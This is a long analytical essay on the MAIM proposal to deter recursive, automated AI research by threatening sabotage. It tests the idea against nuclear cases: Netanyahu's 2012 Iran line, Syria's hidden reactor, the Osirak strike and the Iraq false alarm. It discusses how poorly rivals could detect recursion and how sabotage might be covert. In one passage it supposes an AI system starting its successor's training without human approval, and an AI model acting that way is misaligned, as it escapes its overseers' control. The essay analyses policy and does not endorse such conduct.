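Schelling also observed that a threat to shoot someone if he takes another step works only if he believes that standing still will save him. If he expects to be shot anyway, he may as well keep walking. A state that draws a red line is therefore also promising to leave other states alone if they don't cross it.

The 2012 line carried such a promise for a while. BICOM, a British organisation that promotes understanding of Israel, noted that by choosing a point at least six months away, Netanyahu had signalled that Israel would not openly attack before then. Iran could read the same IAEA reports as everyone else and work out how much room it had. The Arms Control Association's *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline* stressed the risk that the line would become a tripwire for a war that would push Iran into openly seeking the bomb. Israel did not openly strike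 while Iran stayed below the line.

The promise later became less credible. Iran was complying with the JCPOA when the United States left it. When Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, Iran was well past Israel's 2012 line and the American demand for no enrichment. But if American intelligence was right that Iran was not building a weapon, it was still short of the line Obama had set. Defenders of the attack can call it late enforcement of the lines Iran had crossed. Another government could as easily conclude that stopping short of a bomb does not prevent an attack, and that finishing one would be safer.

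### Recursion as the declared line

In a post that David Abecassis of MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gives an example of a line for AI, which is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects rivals to be able to detect and disrupt it. A commenter defending the same line, beneath an article by two of Hendrycks's critics, argues that a state is threatened by the gap between its own AI and its rival's, and that a sudden speedup in research can turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap. Starting a recursion is therefore a bid for dominance in a way that ordinary progress is not.

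Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction had an unmistakable trigger, the launch of nuclear weapons, and that AI has none. They say a developer could approach superintelligence in steps, each too small to justify an attack, and ask at which step China would be expected to act. They allow in a footnote that for states without nuclear weapons the trigger is building one, a line they call "quite clear and visible". The Iranian case suggests that the line is less clear than that. Two close allies could not agree whether it was a weapon or the capability to make one, and an Israeli prime minister and his country's former intelligence chief disagreed about whether Iran had crossed a line drawn on a chart. Unclear triggers were a problem in the nuclear cases too, though the problem is worse for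 AI.

Abecassis sets three tests for a red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others must be able to monitor the line, and the state that draws it must be able to communicate it clearly. Netanyahu's line did well on monitoring, thanks to the IAEA, and fairly well on clarity. It failed the first test because Iran could have broken out from 5% uranium or at a secret plant. A line on recursion has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If Hendrycks is right that recursion is the most credible path to superintelligence, few projects could get there without crossing the line. But nobody outside the developer can measure how close a project is to crossing it, and Abecassis's objection that the line comes very late still stands.

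He also argues that the proposal is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spying. But if a state needs inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed the line, its threat to punish a crossing is not very credible without them, and it can't use that threat to get them. He suggests that states might instead threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI, which he calls unprecedented. Israel did not face this problem in 2012 because inspectors had been in Iran under the Non-Proliferation Treaty since long before anyone drew the line.

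Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line need not be exact to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on inexact words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to shape anyone's behaviour, and they expect continuing talks to sharpen a rough line as the technology develops.

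These comparisons are weaker than they look. Nobody has attacked the grid, but that may be because the threat works or because no rival has yet wanted to. The same doubt applies to Iran's behaviour in 2012. Everyone can also see a power grid collapse, whatever the exact threshold. Legal standards work because a court decides what was reasonable, whereas here the state making the threat would also be the judge. American policy on Taiwan, the familiar example of strategic ambiguity, leaves open whether the United States would fight, but not what counts as an invasion.

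The Iranian record does give vagueness some support. Under Malley's "too close for comfort", Iran never declared enrichment to 90%, although it could have done so at any time, and the warnings may be part of the reason. But Iran also went from its first 60% uranium to enough for many bombs, which looks like failure. The more precise line of 2012 kept Iran below a particular quantity but also showed it how close it could safely come. A recursion line might work the same way. Under a vague line, a developer might keep automating up to the point it guessed to be intolerable. Under a precise one, drawn for example at an AI system starting its successor's training run without human approval, a developer could automate everything else and wait.

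Rivals would have to believe the line, whatever its wording. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi argues that the regime needs common knowledge. Each side must be confident that the other takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop an attempt to build it, and that this effort will either succeed or lead to total war. He notes that North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is a less clear threshold than a bomb, and he thinks a central danger is that a real threat won't be believed. Declaring a line would help make the threat believable, but a government that declared one and then did nothing would face embarrassment or worse.

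An AI regime would find it hardest to match even the partial success of 2012 in promising safety below the line. That promise depends heavily on being able to attribute sabotage, even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, deterrence does not. A developer that kept people in charge of its research and still suffered unexplained failures in its datacentres could not tell an accident from an attack, and might conclude that restraint had not protected it. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly while continuing their own. If real governments did the same, AI projects would routinely face sabotage at every level of automation, and a threat to begin it at recursion would mean little. Abecassis suggests pairing threats with credible assurances, including a share of the benefits of AI.

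### What governments have said

By December 2026 no government appears to have publicly declared that it would answer recursion, or any other stage of automated AI research, with sabotage or force. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has not produced a public threshold either. It still could, since Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify their lines through this sort of channel, and the two governments may already have said things privately. A private warning can deter the government that receives it, but it doesn't inform the companies that would have to stop or the other states that need to know the rule.

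An appeal quoted on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It asked for an agreement rather than a threat, but governments have made neither.

The silence is understandable. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate and bombing a datacentre as unacceptable, so a state that declared a line now would be threatening force over conduct that no treaty forbids. In 2012, Israel could point to six binding Security Council resolutions that Iran was defying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. So far, though, no foreign government has publicly objected to OpenAI's published goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

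## Detecting the approach: Syria's hidden reactor and hidden AI research

A government that declares a red line has to notice when another government approaches it. In Iran, inspectors weighed the declared uranium and reported the figures every few months. No inspectors monitored the undeclared nuclear reactor that Syria built in its eastern desert over about six years. American satellites photographed the large, above-ground building, but neither the United States nor Israel could identify it until six months before Israel destroyed it. MAIM's advocates expect rivals to notice a bid for superintelligence partly because it too would need large buildings.

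### A disguised building

The reactor stood near Al Kibar, in the Deir ez-Zor region, about 800 metres from the Euphrates. American intelligence officials described it to reporters in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Its design followed North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, which uses graphite to slow neutrons and carbon dioxide gas for cooling. Only North Korea had built reactors of this kind in the previous 35 years. They run on natural uranium, so Syria needed no enrichment plant. The IAEA later estimated the reactor's heat output at 25 megawatts or more. By a common rule of thumb, such a reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. At 25 megawatts, 300 days of running would produce about 7 kg, just short of a significant quantity.

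The Yongbyon reactor has a recognisable outline, and the main hall at Al Kibar had a similar one. Once the Syrians had finished the hall, they hid its shape behind thin curtain walls and a light false roof. The site lay in a canyon, and an earth mound blocked the view from below. Analysts looking for a reactor expect to see heavy electrical equipment, large ventilation systems and above all a means of cooling. The Syrians buried their power equipment and piped river water up the canyon to an underground tank.

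| Date | In Syria | What American agencies knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | North Korean nuclear specialists begin working with senior Syrian officials | Fragments that they understood only later |
| 2001 | Construction probably begins | North Korean nuclear organisations were cooperating with Syria |
| 2003 | Construction continues | The cooperation was probably nuclear, at an unknown place |
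| 2005–06 | The building looks complete from outside | There was a joint project near Deir ez-Zor, and a large building of unknown purpose |
| Spring 2007 | Work on the cooling system continues | The building was a reactor |
| August 2007 | Workers finish the pipeline and pump house | The reactor could start without any further visible construction |

Analysts searched images of the desert and noticed the reactor building only after other intelligence had pointed them to the region. They could tell almost nothing about its purpose from the one good older picture in their archive, which showed the exterior already finished.

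Accounts differ on what Israel knew. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, dates the first Israeli intelligence to late 2006. The Israeli military later claimed to have monitored the project for two years, according to WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed A Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor In 2007* (2018). Tamir Pardo, a former head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, called the episode a resounding failure by the Americans, but The Forward's *Israel's Secret Raid On Syria's North Korean-Made Nuclear Reactor* reports that the Mossad had missed the reactor too.

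### The photographs

In early March 2007, Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, who was in the city for a meeting of the IAEA's board. They copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour. According to Makovsky, the files included about three dozen colour photographs taken inside the building, some showing North Korean workers.

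Israel passed the photographs to Washington in April, and President George W. Bush told his intelligence chiefs to check them. In 2008, American officials would not say where their own pictures came from, but they explained how they had tested them. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images of the building. They could also follow a ventilation duct from inside the reactor hall to the window where it came out, which a satellite had photographed. The Energy Department's nuclear specialists and an outside expert agreed that the pictures were genuine. A CIA team assigned to challenge the conclusion decided that if the building was not a reactor, it was a fake one.

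The decisive evidence therefore came from one official's carelessness. Without that evidence, analysts would have had only a strong suspicion about North Korean visitors and a box-shaped building in a canyon, and Israel might not have learned more before the reactor started.

### Six months to decide

Israeli intelligence chiefs showed the photographs to Ehud Olmert, then prime minister, on 8 March 2007. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September, 182 days later. Olmert wanted to act before the reactor started, because a later strike could contaminate the Euphrates. (Ehud Barak, who became defence minister that June, argued that a careful attack soon after start-up would not.)

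Israel spent much of the time trying to persuade the United States to act. Olmert hoped that the Americans would bomb the reactor, and argued in Washington on 19 June that a strike would also send a message to Iran. Bush decided in July to send an envoy to Syria instead, with an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the five permanent members of the Security Council. He told Olmert on 13 July, 86 days after Israel first informed the Americans about the reactor on 18 April. Olmert objected that Syria would stall until the reactor was running. The ultimatum would also have warned Syria that its secret was out, and Elliott Abrams, a White House official, wondered what would then stop President Bashar al-Assad from putting a kindergarten beside the reactor.

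The last visible work on the reactor had finished by early August. An American official told reporters the following year that "anything we could see about this reactor we had already seen". Weeks or months of testing probably remained, but nobody watching from above could have followed it. Israel struck about a month into this period, with no means of knowing exactly how much time it had left.

Six months was soon enough to stop Syria's reactor, because only a few pipes were finished during the delay. An AI recursion running at ten times the ordinary pace, the base case for estimating warning time, would make about five years of progress in 182 days. Israel could probably have acted faster had it not spent nearly three months waiting for Washington, but a government accusing a rival of recursion would also want time to convince its allies.

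### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons programme

American agencies told Bush that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters, and they had high confidence in both claims. They also told him that North Korea was helping to build the reactor, in which they had medium confidence at the time of the strike, and that its purpose was to make fuel for weapons, in which they had only low confidence. They believed all four claims, but had much more evidence for some than for others.

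The intelligence agencies had good reasons to suspect that the reactor was meant for weapons. It had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, and officials could think of no other use for it. But plutonium must be separated from spent fuel before it can be used in a bomb, and the agencies had found neither a reprocessing plant nor any work on a warhead. An official at the briefing explained that their low confidence reflected how much of the conclusion rested on inference, and did not mean that they doubted it.

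Whether intelligence agencies called the site a weapons program still affected the decision. Bush writes in his memoirs that he told Olmert he could not attack a sovereign nation "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". Israel read the same evidence and considered a plutonium reactor in Assad's hands intolerable whether or not anyone had found the rest of a weapons program. The two allies disagreed about whether the capability to build a weapon was enough to justify an attack, and more photographs of the reactor would not have settled that. They had the same disagreement about Iran in 2012.

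Later discoveries suggest that part of the gap was evidence the agencies had failed to find. When a reporter asked in 2008 where Syria would have got its uranium, the officials had nothing they could share. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors back in. In September 2026 the IAEA established that Assad's government had also concealed a plant for making reactor fuel and a store for the fuel and uranium waste (Al-Monitor, 2026). Inspectors found 73 tonnes of uranium, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026). A reactor of the Yongbyon type holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods amounted to roughly one full load.

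According to the same press report, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that only fuel loading remained, but he did not call the programme clearly military. The published list of sites does not include a reprocessing plant. Nineteen years after the strike, the conclusion that Bush's agencies held with least confidence is better supported but still unproven.

### A strike that nobody claimed

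Eight Israeli aircraft dropped about 17 tons of explosives on the building shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, killing at least ten workers. Israel had announced no specific red line for Syria, only a general policy after the Osirak strike that it would not let a hostile neighbour acquire nuclear weapons. Israel did not announce the attack on Syria either.

Israel kept quiet deliberately. Israeli military psychologists who had studied Assad for years advised that he would be less likely to hit back if nobody cornered him in public. To complain about losing the reactor, he would have to admit that he had broken his obligations to the IAEA by hiding it. Israeli officials called the space they left him a "zone of denial". They asked Egypt and Jordan to say nothing, and Washington agreed to keep quiet as well. Syria's news agency claimed that air defences had driven off Israeli planes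 and that the planes had dropped munitions on empty land. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, but it never did.

Silence also limited the diplomatic backlash. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts the near absence of foreign criticism with the outcry over Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, and notes that many governments may have lacked the facts.

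One strike is weak evidence that denial prevents retaliation. Assad had kept out of Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006, so he might have held back anyway. American officials took the theory seriously enough to wait more than seven months before disclosing what they knew. In April 2008 they told reporters that earlier disclosure would have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate, and that the risk had since fallen. By then they wanted to use the case in talks with North Korea and to build pressure on Syria and Iran.

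Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 21 March 2018. Its military chief, Gadi Eisenkot, then said the attack had sent Israel's enemies the same message as in 1981, according to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*. Foreign governments had worked out long before who was responsible, so the message had probably already reached them.

MAIM needs more publicity than the Syrian case had. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage AI projects to be common knowledge, so that a rival holds back before it starts. Syria had received no specific warning and did not hold back. Destroying its reactor was successful prevention after deterrence had failed, or had hardly been tried. A state that publishes its line and then enforces it makes it harder for its rival to pretend that nothing happened. A developer could still blame covert sabotage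 on a bug, since Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. But that excuse works only if few people know that a line was crossed, and a public line is meant to let many people know.

### What inspectors could establish afterwards

Syria demolished what remained of the reactor on 10 October 2007, then buried the site and put up a new building on top. It let the IAEA visit for one day in June 2008. The agency found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles.

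IAEA inspectors based much of their case on the building's plumbing, as described in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Syria claimed that the riverside pumps supplied a water treatment plant about 5 km away. Images from before the bombing showed a pipe leading from the building back to the river, and no connection to the treatment plant. The pumping capacity matched what a 25-megawatt reactor would need for cooling. After the bombing, Syria removed part of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

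That conclusion took almost four years, and firmer evidence came only in August 2026, when inspectors returned to the site. Excavation there had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the IAEA judged consistent with a reactor's. The agency complained in 2011 that it had not received the information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. Israel would have answered that an inspection would have given Syria time to finish. Both points are reasonable, and as a result outsiders had to take the attacker's word for years.

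Routine inspection had not found the reactor either, although Syria had a safeguards agreement throughout. In July 2004 inspectors visited a phosphoric acid plant at Homs and saw hundreds of kilograms of uranium concentrate, while workers were building the reactor at Al Kibar. Inspectors check what a state declares, and they generally need someone to tell them where to look for anything it hides.

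### What a rival could see of a recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared datacentres. They are probably right about the largest ones. At about 1.4 kW per chip, including servers and cooling, a site with 100,000 H100 chips would draw 140 megawatts. It would have to shed more than five times as much heat as the Syrian reactor, whose builders needed a river and a canyon to hide its cooling. Hendrycks and Khoja add that such buildings are too large and too hot to put underground easily.

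But satellites had seen the building at Al Kibar, and analysts could not tell what it was. The table sorts the signs of AI recursion by how an outsider could learn of them.

| Sign | How a rival could observe it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentre buildings | Satellite images | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Power and cooling | Grid connections, substations, heat | Whether the site trains models, serves customers or does research |
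| Chip purchases | Export licences, company accounts, informants | The purpose of the purchase |
| What the chips compute | Hacked systems, insiders or inspectors on site | How far people direct the work |
| Share of research that AI systems do | Internal records and staff | Whether the records are genuine, and whether human approval means anything |

Anyone with satellites and enough time can follow the signs in the first three rows. The signs in the last two rows, which define recursion, are hidden. The Syrian evidence was similarly divided, but inspectors could reject Syria's story once they had examined the pipes, because a reactor needs cooling that a missile store doesn't. A datacentre running a recursion needs the same power, cooling and chips as one answering customers' questions, so details of that infrastructure won't distinguish them. Network traffic might help, because a site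 that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the outside world, but a developer can run both kinds of work at one site.

To see inside, a rival would need something like Othman's photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be easy to spy on most companies, using only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. The Syrian case partly supports them, since photographs from one official's computer exposed a secret that Syria had kept for years. Stolen AI records would be harder to authenticate, though. American analysts could match a photographed duct to a real window, but a satellite could not confirm messages describing a fleet of autonomous researchers. A developer might also exaggerate its automation to investors or understate it to rivals.

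Companies currently reveal much of this themselves. OpenAI publishes how much work its agents do, and Anthropic publishes its automation index and let METR examine its records. A credible threat to sabotage whichever developer automated too much would give all of them a reason to stop sharing this information.

### The objection that nobody could see well enough

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes a four-part argument against MAIM that centres on detection.

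Chips, computing power and datacentres are the easiest things to count, but he doubts that they reliably track progress towards superintelligence, because new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developer had spent far less on it than American companies spent on comparable models. He also expects progress to come in bursts, some too quick for an intelligence service to identify and a government to answer. The work is spread over many companies and sites, at least a dozen of them in the United States. The spying needed to monitor it could itself provoke a crisis, because a service that learns how far a rival has got may also steal the rival's methods.

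From these he derives two kinds of error. A government might miss a new model design and let its rival win. Or it might see China buying large numbers of advanced chips, conclude that a bid for superintelligence had begun, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Arnold thinks uncertainty would push both sides towards the second error. A government that expects its rival to strike on suspicion has a reason to strike earlier, and the rival can reason the same way.

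The DeepSeek example is weaker than the rest. DeepSeek released R1 publicly, so the surprise concerned its cost, and nobody had to discover a secret project. On chips, Hendrycks and colleagues reply that computing power and benchmark performance correlate at over 95% across many orders of magnitude. That makes chips a good guide to which countries can compete, but a poor guide to the start of a recursion, since AI researchers might find better methods while the number of chips stayed the same.

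In their reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but say that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. Without MAIM, governments would still spy and misread what they saw, and they might attack with no agreed ladder of responses. Hendrycks and Khoja add that lax security at most AI companies leaves information open to well-resourced states, and that rivals could accept inspections to avoid mistaken attacks. They don't claim that today's spying and satellites would reliably reveal a recursion.

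This is a good defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger. It does less to support the red line, because a threat against recursion deters a developer only if the developer expects someone to notice, whether or not other policies have the same detection problem. A developer might fear detection even when it is unlikely, but Syria had that fear and still went ahead for six years, and its precautions nearly worked.

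Inspection is the most promising part of the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that would examine a datacentre's code and commands on site and report only whether it was creating dangerous new models. Human inspectors could not easily do this without learning trade secrets. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist and may not arrive in time. Even if they arrived in time, they would examine declared sites, and a state hiding a recursion would run it elsewhere, or on machines it had listed as serving customers.

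### The false alarm over Iraq

The United States was cautious in 2007 because its intelligence agencies had recently been wrong about Iraq, claiming it had weapons programs that did not exist. Makovsky reports that this failure was fresh in everyone's mind.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. A central piece of evidence for the nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were centrifuge parts, but specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had sent to look for the weapons,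 found that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

US intelligence agencies had high confidence in an Iraqi weapons programme that did not exist, and Bush went to war on that judgement. Five years later they had low confidence in a Syrian programme that probably did exist, and on that basis he declined to bomb the reactor. Officials in 2008 said they had learned to separate evidence from assessment through "previous experience", almost certainly meaning Iraq. The change made the agencies' confidence ratings better reflect the evidence, but it also shows how a false alarm can raise the standard of proof for the next case, in which the threat may be genuine.

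The tubes resemble Arnold's example of the chips. In both, outsiders correctly observe a purchase but misjudge its purpose, and the alarming explanation fits the purchase well enough to survive expert dissent. Iraq's past made the error easier, because after the 1991 war inspectors had found a secret nuclear programme much larger than anyone had suspected. In 2002, analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. A rival's AI companies keep most of their research secret for commercial reasons, which would encourage the same interpretation.

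Ordinary AI services are so numerous that they would also produce many more false alarms than aluminium tubes did. Suppose that a country has 50 large AI sites and that one is running a recursion. An intelligence service has a method that recognises a recursion nine times out of ten and wrongly flags an ordinary site one time in ten. On average it will raise 0.9 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about five alarms in six will be false. To make an alarm more likely right than wrong, the service would have to cut its false alarm rate below 2%. These numbers are invented, but each new ordinary datacentre would add to the expected number of false alarms.

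More inspection would reduce the errors only if governments accepted the results. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 their director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. An inspector's findings about a datacentre would also go out of date faster than ElBaradei's finding about the tubes, because chips that serve customers on Monday could be doing something else on Tuesday.

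## Acting before the threshold: the Osirak strike and the sabotage of Natanz

Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, before it had started up, to keep Iraq from getting a bomb. After the 1991 war, inspectors found a secret nuclear programme that Iraq had developed after the strike, and this discovery made the false alarm of 2002 easier to believe. Scholars still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. Governments considering early sabotage of AI projects likewise face the question of whether it would slow those projects or speed them up.

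### A reactor under inspection

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and began negotiating with France for a reactor in 1974. It wanted a graphite model that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor that used ordinary water and was much less suited to making plutonium. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, describes the safeguards in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. French staff would manage the reactor until 1989, IAEA inspectors would visit regularly, cameras would record activity around the core, and France would withhold fuel if it found signs of misuse.

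Israel had reasons to distrust these arrangements. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) reports that Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly in September 1975 that buying the reactor was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel had also disguised the purpose of its own reactor at Dimona, so it knew that a reactor described as civilian could be meant for weapons.

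Israel first tried to talk France out of the sale, then leaked stories to the press that presented Osirak as a bomb project. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core while it awaited shipment in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast. Bombs went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and three scientists connected with the project were assassinated. Ramberg attributes the killings to Israel, while Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible. The project continued, though Ramberg thinks that destroying the core outright would have delayed the reactor by years.

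Iran made the next attempt days after Iraq invaded in September 1980. Its jets bombed the site but hit "only secondary buildings", according to a CIA report quoted by FlaglerLive. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for some months, saying the site was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

On 14 October 1980 Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, proposed an attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor to his security cabinet. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, questioned whether Iraq could build a weapon and whether a raid would work, and they expected serious political damage. Begin prevailed, and on 7 June 1981 eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

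Begin ordered the strike before the reactor started up to avoid spreading radioactive material. The raid left behind about 12 kg of uranium fuel enriched to 93%. France had delivered the fuel in 1980, and Iraq tried to use it ten years later.

### Resolution 487 and the Begin doctrine

On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council called the attack a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. It imposed no sanctions. The United States voted in favour and held back a delivery of F-16s for about two months.

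Begin had already defended the raid in public, saying that without it "Another Holocaust would have happened" (Berenji 2025, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*). He added that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it, a commitment that became known as the Begin doctrine. The doctrine is a much looser red line than the one Netanyahu drew in 2012, because it covers every enemy and gives no quantity or date at which Israel would act.

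Israel has been selective in its preventive strikes on nuclear programs. It struck Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, points out that Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was among the last countries to consider normal relations with Israel. He thinks one reason is that the two countries had not fought a major war.

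The Osirak raid is better described as preventive than pre-emptive. The reactor had not been switched on, and even on Israel's own estimate it would have had to run for about a year to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) reports that defenders of the raid call it pre-emptive and therefore lawful.

### What the reactor could have produced

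Israel claimed the raid had set Iraq back by at least ten years, according to USC Dornsife. Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the delay was as long as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the pilots for making that war easier. These claims assume that Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb, but estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make vary enormously.

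| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to one significant quantity (8 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid's record, 2004 | 25 kg | 4 months |

Reiter collected the annual figures, and the last column is calculated from them. The CIA thought that Iraq could reach 10 kg a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but that the IAEA or the French would probably notice. The Congressional Research Service estimated soon after the raid that a single warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Dawn reported that Richard Wilson, a physicist who visited the ruins, later challenged any scientist to show him how Iraq could have developed a weapon there.

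Reiter's argument relies more on inspection than on how much plutonium the reactor could produce. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians in the building every day. It would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France controlled the supply. By the late 1970s France was developing a fuel enriched to only about 7%, which was less useful for making plutonium and useless in a bomb. France tried to substitute this for the weapons-grade fuel in the contract, but Iraq refused. *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021) reports leaked documents showing that France had secret plans to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

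Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq could have obstructed the inspectors. It had done so after the Iranian attack, and in January 1981 it blacked out the site because of the war, which would have made cameras useless. The French staff's right to stay also ended in 1989. The IAEA's later record in Iraq supports some of this distrust, since Iraq did part of its secret work in the 1980s at the same complex that inspectors were visiting. But those inspectors came only occasionally, whereas French staff would have been running Osirak. Reiter's case is therefore strong for the 1980s and weaker after 1989.

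Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy* (2006), makes the simpler objection that Iraq had made no move to build the plant it would need to separate plutonium from the spent fuel on a significant scale. Italy had sold Iraq shielded laboratories that could have separated small amounts, so the plutonium route was slow and conspicuous but not completely closed.

### The secret programme

Reiter also argues the attack made Saddam more determined. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar advised him to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build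 walls that would blow outwards in a bombing, leaving the structure standing.

According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These figures come partly from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist. Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar", and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to think that he exaggerated. +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi* cites a book by the journalist Bob Woodward that gives a figure of 5,000 people. The programme almost certainly grew a great deal, but the exact increase is uncertain.

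It is less clear when and why Iraq turned to a secret programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who used Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, dates the programme to September 1981, in a passage quoted by the New Statesman. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Iraq Survey Group's report, which says that the raid and Iraq's failure to rebuild the reactor led it to secret enrichment "by the mid-1980s". On the second account, France's refusal to rebuild the reactor mattered as well as the raid. Had France agreed, Iraq might have kept more of its effort at a site where foreigners worked.

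By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected the 1,000 to be ready by 1993 or 1994 and to give Iraq enough uranium for one bomb, while Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two by 1995. After invading Kuwait, Iraq tried a faster route. It planned to take the 12 kg of French fuel and about 14 kg of uranium enriched to 80%, both under IAEA supervision, and to enrich the second batch further. Together they contained about 22 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than a significant quantity. The war began before Iraq could finish.

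Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites in 1991 but missed much of the programme. UN inspectors found and dismantled the rest.

Reiter and Betts disagree about how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Betts thinks it was very near, and that Saddam might have had one if he had waited another year to invade Kuwait. Reiter thinks a bomb was still some years away because Iraqi scientists had not solved several design problems, including the explosive lenses that compress the core. If Reiter is right, a decade of much greater effort still had not produced a bomb, which weakens the claim that the raid hastened one. The same design problems would have delayed a plutonium bomb, so his view also undermines the claim that the raid saved the coalition from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991.

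### Whether it bought time

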